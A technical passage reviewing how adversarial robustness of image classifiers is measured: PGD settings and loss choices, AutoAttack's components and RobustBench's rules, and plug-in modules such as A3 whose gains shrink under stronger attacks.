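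A network's survival rate under the short attack did not predict how much it would lose under the longer one (rank correlation −0.006). A better predictor was how much further the ten-step attack lowered the correct class's lead than a single large step did, relative to the drop predicted from the initial gradient. This had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the loss. The reason is probably that a single step follows a straight line, so a large difference means that the best direction changes along the way, and a short attack may stop before it has finished following it. Researchers still use short attacks because they take less compute. The short attack took about two GPU-hours for the whole set of networks, and the longer one took 41.

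More steps don't help much if their size is wrong. Very small steps may never get far from the starting point, while large ones jump over the best values. In the single-value example, if the loss were highest at 105/255, steps of 2/255 from 100/255 would end up alternating between 104/255 and 106/255. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD on adversarially trained networks with fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss usually leveled off early, at a lower value than the one reached by their own version of the attack, which adjusts the step size automatically. A flat loss curve therefore shows that this attack has stopped improving, but a better one might still find more errors.

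The best step size also depends on the model. In a wider comparison, Croce and Hein found that a step size of 2ε, which can move a value from one edge of the budget to the other in a single step, worked best mainly on defenses that distorted the gradient. An evaluator who tunes the step size on the base model and reuses it on the defended model may therefore run a weaker attack without noticing.

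### A loss that points the wrong way

PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. But the attacker's goal is for a wrong class to get the highest logit, the raw score that the model converts to a probability. A margin loss, the highest wrong logit minus the correct class's logit, targets this goal more directly.

Changing only the loss can shift measured robust accuracy by several points. Croce and Hein ran PGD on 43 defended models with the same step size and measured an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, found similar differences on recent adversarially trained networks, using 100 steps per run and automatically adjusted step sizes for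 every attack. For a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR, a rescaled margin loss from AutoAttack. It fell to 67.29% when they aimed separate runs at different wrong classes, which took about seven times as long. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to DLR gave 67.67% with the compute of a single run.

A margin loss can also steer the attack in the wrong direction. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the wrong logit and one that lowers the correct logit. Ma and colleagues use the term "imbalanced gradients" for cases in which one part overwhelms the other and sends the attack in a poor direction. In their example, the input is a single number that starts at 0, and the attacker can change it to anything between −2 and +2. Near 0, the correct logit falls steeply toward the right, while the wrong logit rises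 more gently toward the left. The steeper part determines the gradient's direction, so the attack moves right to +2, where the correct class is still ahead, although it would have succeeded at −2.

Their Margin Decomposition (MD) attack works around the problem by spending the first 20 of its 100 steps on just one of the two parts, alternating between them from one restart to the next. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin loss. Ma and colleagues tried it on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. Five of them show the range of results:

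| Training recipe | PGD | MD attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.45% |
| Sense | 60.61% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 39.39% | 36.61% |
| FeaScatter | 69.35% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Adv-Interp | 73.05% | 45.07% | 36.46% |

Adv-Interp looked like the most robust of the 17 models under PGD, but under AutoAttack it and the three other modified recipes were less robust than standard adversarial training. The MD attack found most of the errors that PGD had missed, but robust accuracy was even lower under AutoAttack, so MD missed some too.

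Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, which Bilateral, FeaScatter and Adv-Interp all use. Label smoothing trains a network to give the correct class less than full probability and to spread the rest over the other classes. To test their suspicion, they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training and changed nothing else. Robust accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell slightly under the MD attack, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain of almost six points under PGD therefore did not reflect a measurable improvement in robustness.

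### Gradients that vanish when logits are large

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 can completely stop PGD from finding adversarial examples, even though they still exist. The highest logit stays the highest, so no prediction changes and true robust accuracy stays the same.

With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = q · ∇ₓ(wrong logit − correct logit),

where q is the probability of the wrong class. If the correct logit leads by 2, then q = 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and the attack has a clear direction to follow. After the multiplication the lead is 200 and q is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The logits' own gradients are now 100 times larger, but this makes almost no difference to such a tiny number. Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, can't store positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records q as zero. The whole gradient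 becomes zero, its sign is zero too, and no color value moves. The attack ends where it started, and the measured robust accuracy is roughly the accuracy on images with random noise.

This happened with Neural level sets, a published defense for CIFAR-10. Yu and Xu (2023) calculate in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero once the gap between the top two logits exceeds about 103 in single precision, or 744 in double precision. For many images, this network's gap was in the thousands. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, but 40.07% when the same attack used a margin loss. Croce and Hein estimated the network's robustness much more accurately, even with cross-entropy, by dividing its logits by a constant.

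Yu and Xu's remedy, the MIFPE loss ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), rescales the logits automatically at every step:

MIFPE loss = cross-entropy of T · z / (z₁ − z₂).

Here z is the list of logits, z₁ and z₂ are the highest and second-highest, and T is set to 1. The attack treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The top logit therefore always leads by exactly 1 inside the loss, whatever the model's original scale. Yu and Xu compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD:

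| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 29.60% | 29.22% |

The best known figures come from combinations of attacks with at least 4,900 steps, so MIFPE gets close to them with a small fraction of the computation.

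The explanation is clear for Neural level sets but less so for the other models. In the TRADES network, for example, the top logit never led by more than about 10, far too little for the gradient to become zero. Yu and Xu attribute the remaining gains to rounding errors, but they found that switching to double precision, which makes rounding errors far smaller, left the robust accuracy under PGD nearly unchanged. Rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the loss gives to each wrong class, which may account for some of the improvement.

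*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later derived a value of T for each step that should minimize the rounding error. Compared with T = 1, this lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.19 points on the paper's CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, and was slightly less effective on two ImageNet models.

Rescaling can't fix a loss that has the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense with extra "dummy" classes that absorb attacks, and measured 63.10% accuracy with MIFPE and 35.60% with a loss designed for that defense. Rescaling also can't help when a preprocessing step blocks the gradient before it reaches the image.

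### Settings and checks that make a figure informative

A useful description of a PGD test might be "ℓ∞, ε = 8/255, 100 steps of 2/255, five random restarts, cross-entropy and margin losses, success at any step, gradients through the complete system." With these details, another researcher could repeat the test and see which failures it might have missed, which they couldn't do from the label "PGD-20" alone.

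*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting two curves instead of a single number, one showing accuracy against attack strength and the other against perturbation budget. For PGD, attack strength is the number of steps, and Carlini and colleagues advise checking that doubling it doesn't produce more errors. If accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps tested, the reported figure is too high. With plug-in defenses, it helps to plot the base model too, since a component that only slows the attack will look like an improvement until the curves for the base and defended models both flatten.

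The budget curve should never rise, and it should continue until accuracy reaches zero. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change every color value by more than half the full range can turn any photograph into the same uniform gray image, so no classifier can tell the photographs apart. They mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, well past that point. Its attack, a single gradient step, must have missed many errors.

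Restarts can reveal errors that extra steps don't. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 57.4% robust accuracy, and an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered this only to 57.2%. An outside evaluator ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 test images and measured 52.9%. Changing the loss can also reveal errors, with much less computation. Yu and Xu measured 55.10% for what appears to be the same network, using a single 100-step run of PGD with MIFPE on the full test set. The two results are hard to compare exactly because the restart test used fewer images, but the MIFPE run used a thousandth of the steps per image.

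Several losses are therefore worth trying even when the other checks find no problem. The four modified recipes in Ma and colleagues' table all passed the usual tests for obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that are missing, wrong or uninformative. PGD did better than single-step and black-box attacks, and it reached 100% success when the perturbation size was unlimited. On images where PGD failed, trying 100,000 random changes per image found no errors either. Yet even PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each left Adv-Interp at 70.70% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images, about 34 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack.

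## How AutoAttack works and what RobustBench accepts

AutoAttack found many more errors than PGD on Adv-Interp because it combines attacks that use different losses and search in different ways. Extra computation does not explain the gap, since AutoAttack takes fewer steps than the 100 restarts of PGD did. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so two research groups that test the same model should get nearly the same figure, and neither can weaken the attack by choosing a poor step size. However, AutoAttack does not adapt to components added to the model.

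An attack's cost depends on its forward passes, which compute the model's output, and its backward passes, which compute a gradient. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted both for an image that survives all four attacks:

| Attack | Runs per image | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 steps | 200 |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 steps | 1,800 |
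| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 steps | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

### APGD and its step size

APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with a rule for changing the step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and makes them smaller when progress slows. The attack reviews its progress at checkpoints that come closer together over time. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either condition holds:

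- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. With a budget of 8/255, for example, the first steps are 16/255. If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the step size drops to 8/255. If the attack halved the step size at every checkpoint, it would reach 0.125/255 by step 94. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the small late ones refine the best result. APGD also uses momentum, so each step keeps a quarter of the previous movement.

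The rule helps, but the choice of loss matters more. With cross-entropy, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of Croce and Hein's 43 defended models, but its average robust accuracy was 54.00%, less than one percentage point below PGD's. With the DLR loss, APGD's average fell to 48.53%.

### The DLR loss

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". If z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits, then

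DLR loss = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₁ − z₃).

The loss is negative while the model is correct and becomes positive once a wrong class takes the lead. Suppose that the logits are 8, 5, 2 and 1, and that the first class is correct. The loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5. Any positive factor c cancels in the same way:

−(c·z_y − c·highest wrong logit) / (c·z₁ − c·z₃) = DLR loss.

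Very large logits therefore can't make this loss go flat, as they do with cross-entropy on Neural level sets.

The targeted form pushes the image toward one chosen wrong class t:

targeted DLR loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2).

The denominator has to change because the original one would equal the numerator when t is the third-ranked class and the image is correctly classified. The loss would then be exactly −1 everywhere nearby, so the attack would have no direction to follow.

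AutoAttack runs this attack once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. An untargeted attack always pushes toward whichever wrong class is currently ahead, even if another would be easier to reach. Adv-Interp's accuracy was 49.40% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and five restarts, and 37.54% under the nine targeted runs.

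### FAB and Square Attack

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error, whereas PGD looks for the highest loss within the budget. At each step, FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat and moves toward the nearest point on it, while also pulling the image back toward the original. After finding an error, it tries to shrink the change. AutoAttack counts the result as a success only if the final change is no larger than ε. The untargeted version of FAB needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses nine targets for FAB as well.

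Square Attack, the score-based query attack, recolors randomly placed squares, which get smaller as the attack proceeds. On most robust models it is much weaker than the gradient attacks, but it still works when the gradients are useless.

Croce and Hein also ran each attack alone on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The last model in this selection, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output can jump when the image changes slightly.

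| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adv-Interp | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On k-winners-take-all, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, while Square Attack did better than every gradient-based attack. Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the four attacks. Across the study's 49 deterministic models, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

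### The order of the attacks and the three versions

AutoAttack first sets aside the images that the model misclassifies without any attack. It then runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD, targeted FAB and Square Attack on the rest, in that order. Each attack runs only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. This saves a lot of time, because the fastest attack usually finds most of the errors and the slowest runs only on the images that are left.

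The order also affects how to read the program's output. In the 50-image demonstration by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy found errors for 19 of 46 images, and APGD with the DLR loss then found one more among the remaining 27. The second attack wasn't run on the first 19 images, so its low count doesn't show that it is weak.

Croce and Hein's documentation for *AutoAttack* (2020) describes three versions:

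| Version | Attacks | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| standard | The four above | Deterministic models |
| plus | The four above, with five restarts for APGD with cross-entropy, and untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB with five restarts each | A more expensive test of the same models |
| rand | Untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR, averaging 20 gradients at each step | Randomized models |

The rand version omits FAB and Square Attack, and it judges success from a single random evaluation. Liu, Liu and colleagues set out to fix that fault in *AutoAttackFix*. The name "AutoAttack" alone therefore doesn't identify the test. The standard version also changed in August 2020, when Croce and Hein replaced untargeted APGD-DLR and FAB with their targeted forms, so a figure from earlier that year may come from a weaker set of attacks. The software also accepts a custom list of attacks. *Sensitivity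 as a Double-Edged Sword*, for instance, leaves out FAB because that attack was much less effective on the paper's models.

### The 2020 study

To show that a fixed test could replace tuning by hand, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining model, it was 0.03 points higher than the original figure, which came from a PGD variant that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

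Robust accuracy changed by less than six points for 16 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, and fell by more than 11 points for the other nine. Most of the 16 used fairly ordinary adversarial training, and PGD had overestimated their robustness only slightly. Five of the nine large falls came from Sense, Bilateral, FeaScatter and Adv-Interp, whose robustness PGD also overestimated in Ma and colleagues' later tests. Some of the differences are inexact because a few papers had reported accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models.

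They reported randomized defenses separately. In all nine cases, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. These counts overstate the evidence for the averaged-gradient method, because six of the cases came from one family of models with so little randomness that the ordinary attacks could be used. They averaged gradients only for the other three, where accuracy was 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 points below the published figures. They left FAB out of those tests because it stops very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can make the model classify the image correctly again.

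All these results describe defenses from 2020 or earlier, and many later papers used AutoAttack from the start. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

### What RobustBench accepts

AutoAttack became the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard, but only for certain kinds of models. Croce and colleagues accept a classifier if it meets three conditions:

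- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero. If they are zero, as they are when a defense rounds the input, gradient attacks can't work. Evaluators then need query attacks, which are weaker, or a smooth stand-in that someone has to choose for each defense.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image. Random outputs make gradients noisy, and averaging them doesn't always solve the problem. They also make robust accuracy harder to define, since the same image may be classified correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.
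- It doesn't run an optimization loop when it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive, so attacks on these defenses usually need losses designed by hand.

The maintainers think defenses that break these conditions often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They make an exception for defenses that come with a proof. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer a reliable measurement to one open to every defense. They have promised to relax the conditions if a reliable standard test for the excluded defenses appears.

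Many plug-in defenses fall outside these limits. Among the transformations Guo and colleagues tested, bit-depth reduction has zero gradients almost everywhere, random cropping gives varying outputs, and total variance minimization both selects pixels at random and solves an optimization problem for each image. Diffusion purifiers usually add random noise. A paper can run AutoAttack on such a system and print the result beside RobustBench scores, but that result is less trustworthy. The RobustBench maintainers excluded these systems because they don't expect AutoAttack to measure them accurately.

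Modules inside the network are more likely to qualify because they are often deterministic and differentiable. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee an accurate measurement. MeanSparse is on the leaderboard even though AutoAttack overstates its robustness, and the conditions do not exclude "dummy" classes, which make the loss a poor measure of the attack's success without blocking the gradient.

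A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, so the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model based on a self-reported AutoAttack result, but they mark that result as unverified.

### The leaderboard's columns and warnings

RobustBench lists each entry's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and best known robust accuracy, and ranks entries by the last. MeanSparse on a WideResNet-94-16 therefore ranks second on the CIFAR-10 board for ℓ∞ attacks, although it has the highest AutoAttack accuracy.

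In April 2026 the board had 99 entries, and for 16 of them the best known figure was below the AutoAttack figure. Eleven of these 16 are adversarially trained networks without an added component. Other attacks lowered their robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The remaining five have larger gaps:

| Entry | AutoAttack minus best known |
|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 11.10 points |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 7.08 points |
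| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 3.14 points |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 2.18 points |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 0.37 points |

All five have an unusual layer, an added module or a second network. This is strong evidence that AutoAttack measures plain adversarially trained models well and can be several points off for models with plug-in components. For the other 83 entries, the two columns may agree only because nobody has submitted a better attack.

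Results on a k-winners-take-all model prompted a further column, "AA eval. potentially unreliable". Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack lowered this model's accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Increasing Square Attack's restarts from one to 30 reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

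Only k-winners-take-all and the neural ODE block have this flag on the April 2026 board. Another 32 entries, mostly from 2020 or earlier, are marked "Unknown". Neither MeanSparse entry has a flag, although AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of each by two to three points. The warning appears only if Square Attack finds errors that the gradient attacks missed, so a component that hides errors from the gradient attacks triggers no warning if Square Attack is too weak to find them.

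AutoAttack also checks automatically for signs that its standard version may be unsuitable, such as outputs that vary between runs or gradient calculations inside the classifier. If it finds any, it prints a warning but still reports a robust accuracy. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes how AutoAttack failed on a simple randomized ensemble of networks, and calls the warning about randomness "easy-to-miss". The checks examine only the model the evaluator supplies, so they give no warning if someone attacks the base model alone and adds a purifier afterward.

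### Leading scores

The newest available copies of the RobustBench tables, from April and May 2026, have these models in first place:

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

All three are adversarially trained networks without a plug-in component. The CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leader dates from 2024 and used 300 million synthetic images in training. The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 study had 59.53% robust accuracy at the same budget, so the top score has since risen by about 14 points. MeanSparse models rank second on both CIFAR-10 lists and third on ImageNet with 58.92%.

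Small gaps near the top mean little, especially on ImageNet. The second-ranked ImageNet model has 59.56% robust accuracy, 0.12 points behind the first. The evaluation example in Croce and colleagues' documentation uses 5,000 ImageNet images, and the gap in a sample that size would be six images.

The ImageNet table is also incomplete, because it covers only models that RobustBench distributes. It leaves out the billion-parameter model with a reported 71.0% under AutoAttack, so a new defense may beat every model in the table and still be well short of the best published figure.

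### Stronger and cheaper standard attacks

Since 2024, researchers have tried to improve on AutoAttack without designing a new attack for each defense. Some of this work mainly saves computation. For example, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's hybrid version of APGD switches losses partway through a run.

Melamed and colleagues instead changed how the attack picks its targets. On ImageNet, the nine classes with the highest logits may not include the easiest one to reach. Their method, MALT, estimates the distance to each wrong class j as

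estimated distance = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖.

The numerator is the lead the attack must overcome, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. If one class trails by 2 and the lead shrinks at a rate of 1, the estimated distance is 2. If another class trails by 3 and the lead shrinks at a rate of 3, the estimated distance is 1. AutoAttack would rank the first class higher, but MALT would start with the second. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact ℓ2 distance to the boundary with each class. Melamed and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear over these short distances for the ranking to be useful.

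MALT computes this estimate for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD on the nearest nine. It needs 1,900 passes per image, compared with AutoAttack's 9,727. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and a few more. In two ImageNet examples, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit, so AutoAttack never tried them.

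MALT lowers robust accuracy only slightly. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, one model's score drops from 42.67% to 42.66% and another's from 38.83% to 38.77%, or one and six images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10, choosing targets differently can't reveal new errors, because AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose a larger change to evaluation, using attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error in each image, much as FAB does. One set of results then gives robust accuracy at every ε, because an image counts as robust at a given ε if its smallest known perturbation is larger than ε. The evaluator also chooses the total number of passes, and the method gives more of them to the attacks that bring the largest improvement per pass.

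They tested these combinations on 13 defenses that weren't used to select the attacks. With 4,000 passes per image, the ℓ2 combination matched or exceeded AutoAttack on 12 of them, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes. The ℓ∞ combination did so on 10. These comparisons cover the whole curve of accuracy against budget, so they don't show how far a model's score would fall at 8/255.

Changing the perturbation budget ε also changed the models' ranking. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places, and under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved at least two. A ranking at the usual budget may therefore not hold at another.

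These comparisons use a measure from AttackBench, a framework that *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes. The measure compares each attack's result on an image with the best result that any attack in a large collection found for that image. It is useful for choosing among known attacks, but if a component misleads every attack in the collection, an attack can get a perfect score and still greatly overstate robustness.

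Other researchers have asked whether AutoAttack needs all four of its parts. Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More*, added the attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255. Three of their models were ordinary adversarially trained networks, and the fourth was a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on obfuscated gradients. The table shows the share of images for which the attacks had found an error:

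| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the three ordinary networks, FAB and Square Attack together added at most 0.1 points. They accounted for almost 80% of the computation on the WideResNet, raising the average from 1,440 to 6,683 passes per image. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for models like these.

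The sparse ResNet-18 is a reason not to apply that advice to plug-in defenses. Square Attack made it misclassify another 10.9% of the images after all the gradient attacks had finished. An evaluator who dropped Square Attack to save time would have missed those errors and lost the comparison that triggers AutoAttack's warning.

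## When PGD and AutoAttack disagree: modules inserted inside the network

Modules placed between a network's layers usually let gradients through, so researchers can run both PGD and AutoAttack on the complete system. A module's measured benefit can differ greatly between the two attacks. Gonçalves and colleagues compare A3 with seven other plug-in methods on the same base networks, so their results are good practice for reading such figures.

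### What the modules do

Each layer of an image network outputs a stack of channels, which are grids of numbers that each show where in the image one learned pattern appears. Designers of feature modules think that attacks work partly by activating channels that have little to do with the correct class. CAS and CIFS estimate how much each channel matters for the prediction and turn down the unimportant ones. FSR and FTA2C separate out the features that attacks change most easily and use extra layers to repair them. FPCM adjusts the high- and low-frequency parts of the features, and EMFF combines several layers according to how uncertain each one is. RiFT only fine-tunes existing weights, without adding a module.

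A3 (Activation Amplification and Attenuation) rescales the channels. It averages each channel over the image, passes the averages through a small learned layer, and gives each channel a mask value close to 0 or 1. It then adds up the sizes of all the activations (s₁) and of those in channels with a mask value of 1 (s₂), and computes

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁).

Channels with a mask value of 1 are multiplied by 1 − f, and the others by f. For example, if s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 100, then f is about 0.67, so the first group is scaled to 33% of its original values and the second to 67%. During training, A3 also computes an amplified version of the activations. One extra loss penalizes the network if it does worse with the weakened activations than with the amplified ones, and another penalizes differences between its outputs for clean and attacked images. At test time, A3 uses only the weakened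 activations.

### Eight methods on one network

These are the results for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255. PGD-20 takes 20 steps of 0.8/255.

| Method added | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Change under PGD-20 | Change under AutoAttack | Gap between the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.12% | 44.28% | | | 4.84 |
| CAS | 50.02% | 43.40% | +0.90 | −0.88 | 6.62 |
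| CIFS | 51.30% | 43.65% | +2.18 | −0.63 | 7.65 |
| FSR | 51.45% | 45.92% | +2.33 | +1.64 | 5.53 |
| FPCM | 49.92% | 46.14% | +0.80 | +1.86 | 3.78 |
| RiFT | 50.79% | 46.21% | +1.67 | +1.93 | 4.58 |
| EMFF | 51.04% | 45.84% | +1.92 | +1.56 | 5.20 |
| FTA2C | 52.03% | 45.42% | +2.91 | +1.14 | 6.61 |
| A3 | 58.66% | 47.28% | +9.54 | +3.00 | 11.38 |

A3's gain under PGD-20 is more than three times that of any other method. It is still first under AutoAttack, but only about one point ahead of RiFT. FPCM rises from last of the eight methods under PGD-20 to third under AutoAttack, while FTA2C drops from second to sixth.

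CAS and CIFS raise accuracy under PGD-20 and lower it under AutoAttack. Gonçalves and colleagues tested 18 combinations of three datasets, two networks and three training recipes, and both modules lowered AutoAttack accuracy in every one. A loss of less than one point on a single trained network could be chance, but losses in all 18 combinations are harder to explain that way.

The gap column gives the minimum percentage of test images for which PGD-20 missed an existing adversarial example. On the A3 network, 47.28% of the images survived AutoAttack, 11.38 points fewer than survived PGD-20. On the base network, the gap is 4.84 points. If AutoAttack is equally thorough on both networks, about 6.5 of the 9.5 points that A3 gains under PGD-20 come from PGD-20 missing more adversarial examples.

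### Switching the module off

Gonçalves and colleagues also tested the trained A3 network with the module switched off, so the activations passed through unchanged. This helps separate what the network learned during training from what the module does at test time. The C&W attack in the table is PGD with a margin loss, run for 30 steps.

| Attack | Base network | A3 network, module off | A3 network, module on | Added by switching it on |
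|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 49.12% | 51.56% | 58.66% | +7.10 |
| PGD-100 | 47.51% | 48.87% | 57.01% | +8.14 |
| C&W | 48.19% | 51.62% | 52.33% | +0.71 |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 46.72% | 47.28% | +0.56 |

The A3 network with its module off beats the base network by 2.44 points under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack. Switching the module on adds another 7.10 points under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack. This suggests most of the AutoAttack gain comes from training, while most of the PGD-20 gain comes from the module's effect on the attack.

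The C&W row points to a likely cause. On the base network, 30 steps with the margin loss were slightly less effective than 100 steps of ordinary PGD. On the A3 network with the module on, they left accuracy 4.68 points lower. The gradients therefore contain useful information, but the cross-entropy loss seems to make poor use of it. Its gradient is

∇ₓL = sum over wrong classes j of pⱼ · ∇ₓ(zⱼ − z_y),

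where pⱼ is the probability of class j and z_y is the correct logit. A3 makes the network less confident. When PGD-100 succeeds, the network's average confidence in its wrong answer is 43.78% with A3 and 63.77% without it. If the probabilities are spread over more classes, PGD pushes toward several wrong classes at once and may not get any of them past the correct one. Label smoothing, which also spreads out the probabilities, inflated PGD accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Nobody has tested this explanation on A3.

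Two of A3's design choices show the same pattern. Replacing the logarithms in f with the plain ratio s₂/s₁ lowers accuracy by 6.71 points under PGD-20 and by 0.43 points under AutoAttack. Replacing the smooth mask with a hard threshold lowers it by 6.43 and 0.45 points, respectively. Choosing between these versions by PGD accuracy would mostly favor those on which PGD misses adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds.

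The comparison does not prove that the module is useless at test time, because the network was never trained to work with the module off. The match at 2.44 points is also partly a coincidence, since the corresponding gain under PGD-100 is 1.36 points. The 0.56 points are only a difference between two upper bounds.

### The case for A3

Gonçalves and colleagues anticipated the objection that A3 might only obstruct attacks. They chose a differentiable mask because an earlier defense, k-winners-take-all, had failed with a selection step that was not differentiable. They also ran three checks for obfuscated gradients, based on guidelines from Athalye and colleagues:

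- **More steps should find more errors.** They ran PGD with between 1 and 200 steps. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and the gap between A3 and the base network stayed about the same.
- **A larger budget should find more errors.** They raised ε from 2/255 to 64/255, with 20 steps each time, and accuracy kept falling. A3's lead was largest around 16/255. In their view, smaller budgets are too weak to separate the networks, and the largest ones distort the images too much for either.
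- **White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks.** Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, Square Attack, the only black-box one, found the fewest errors.

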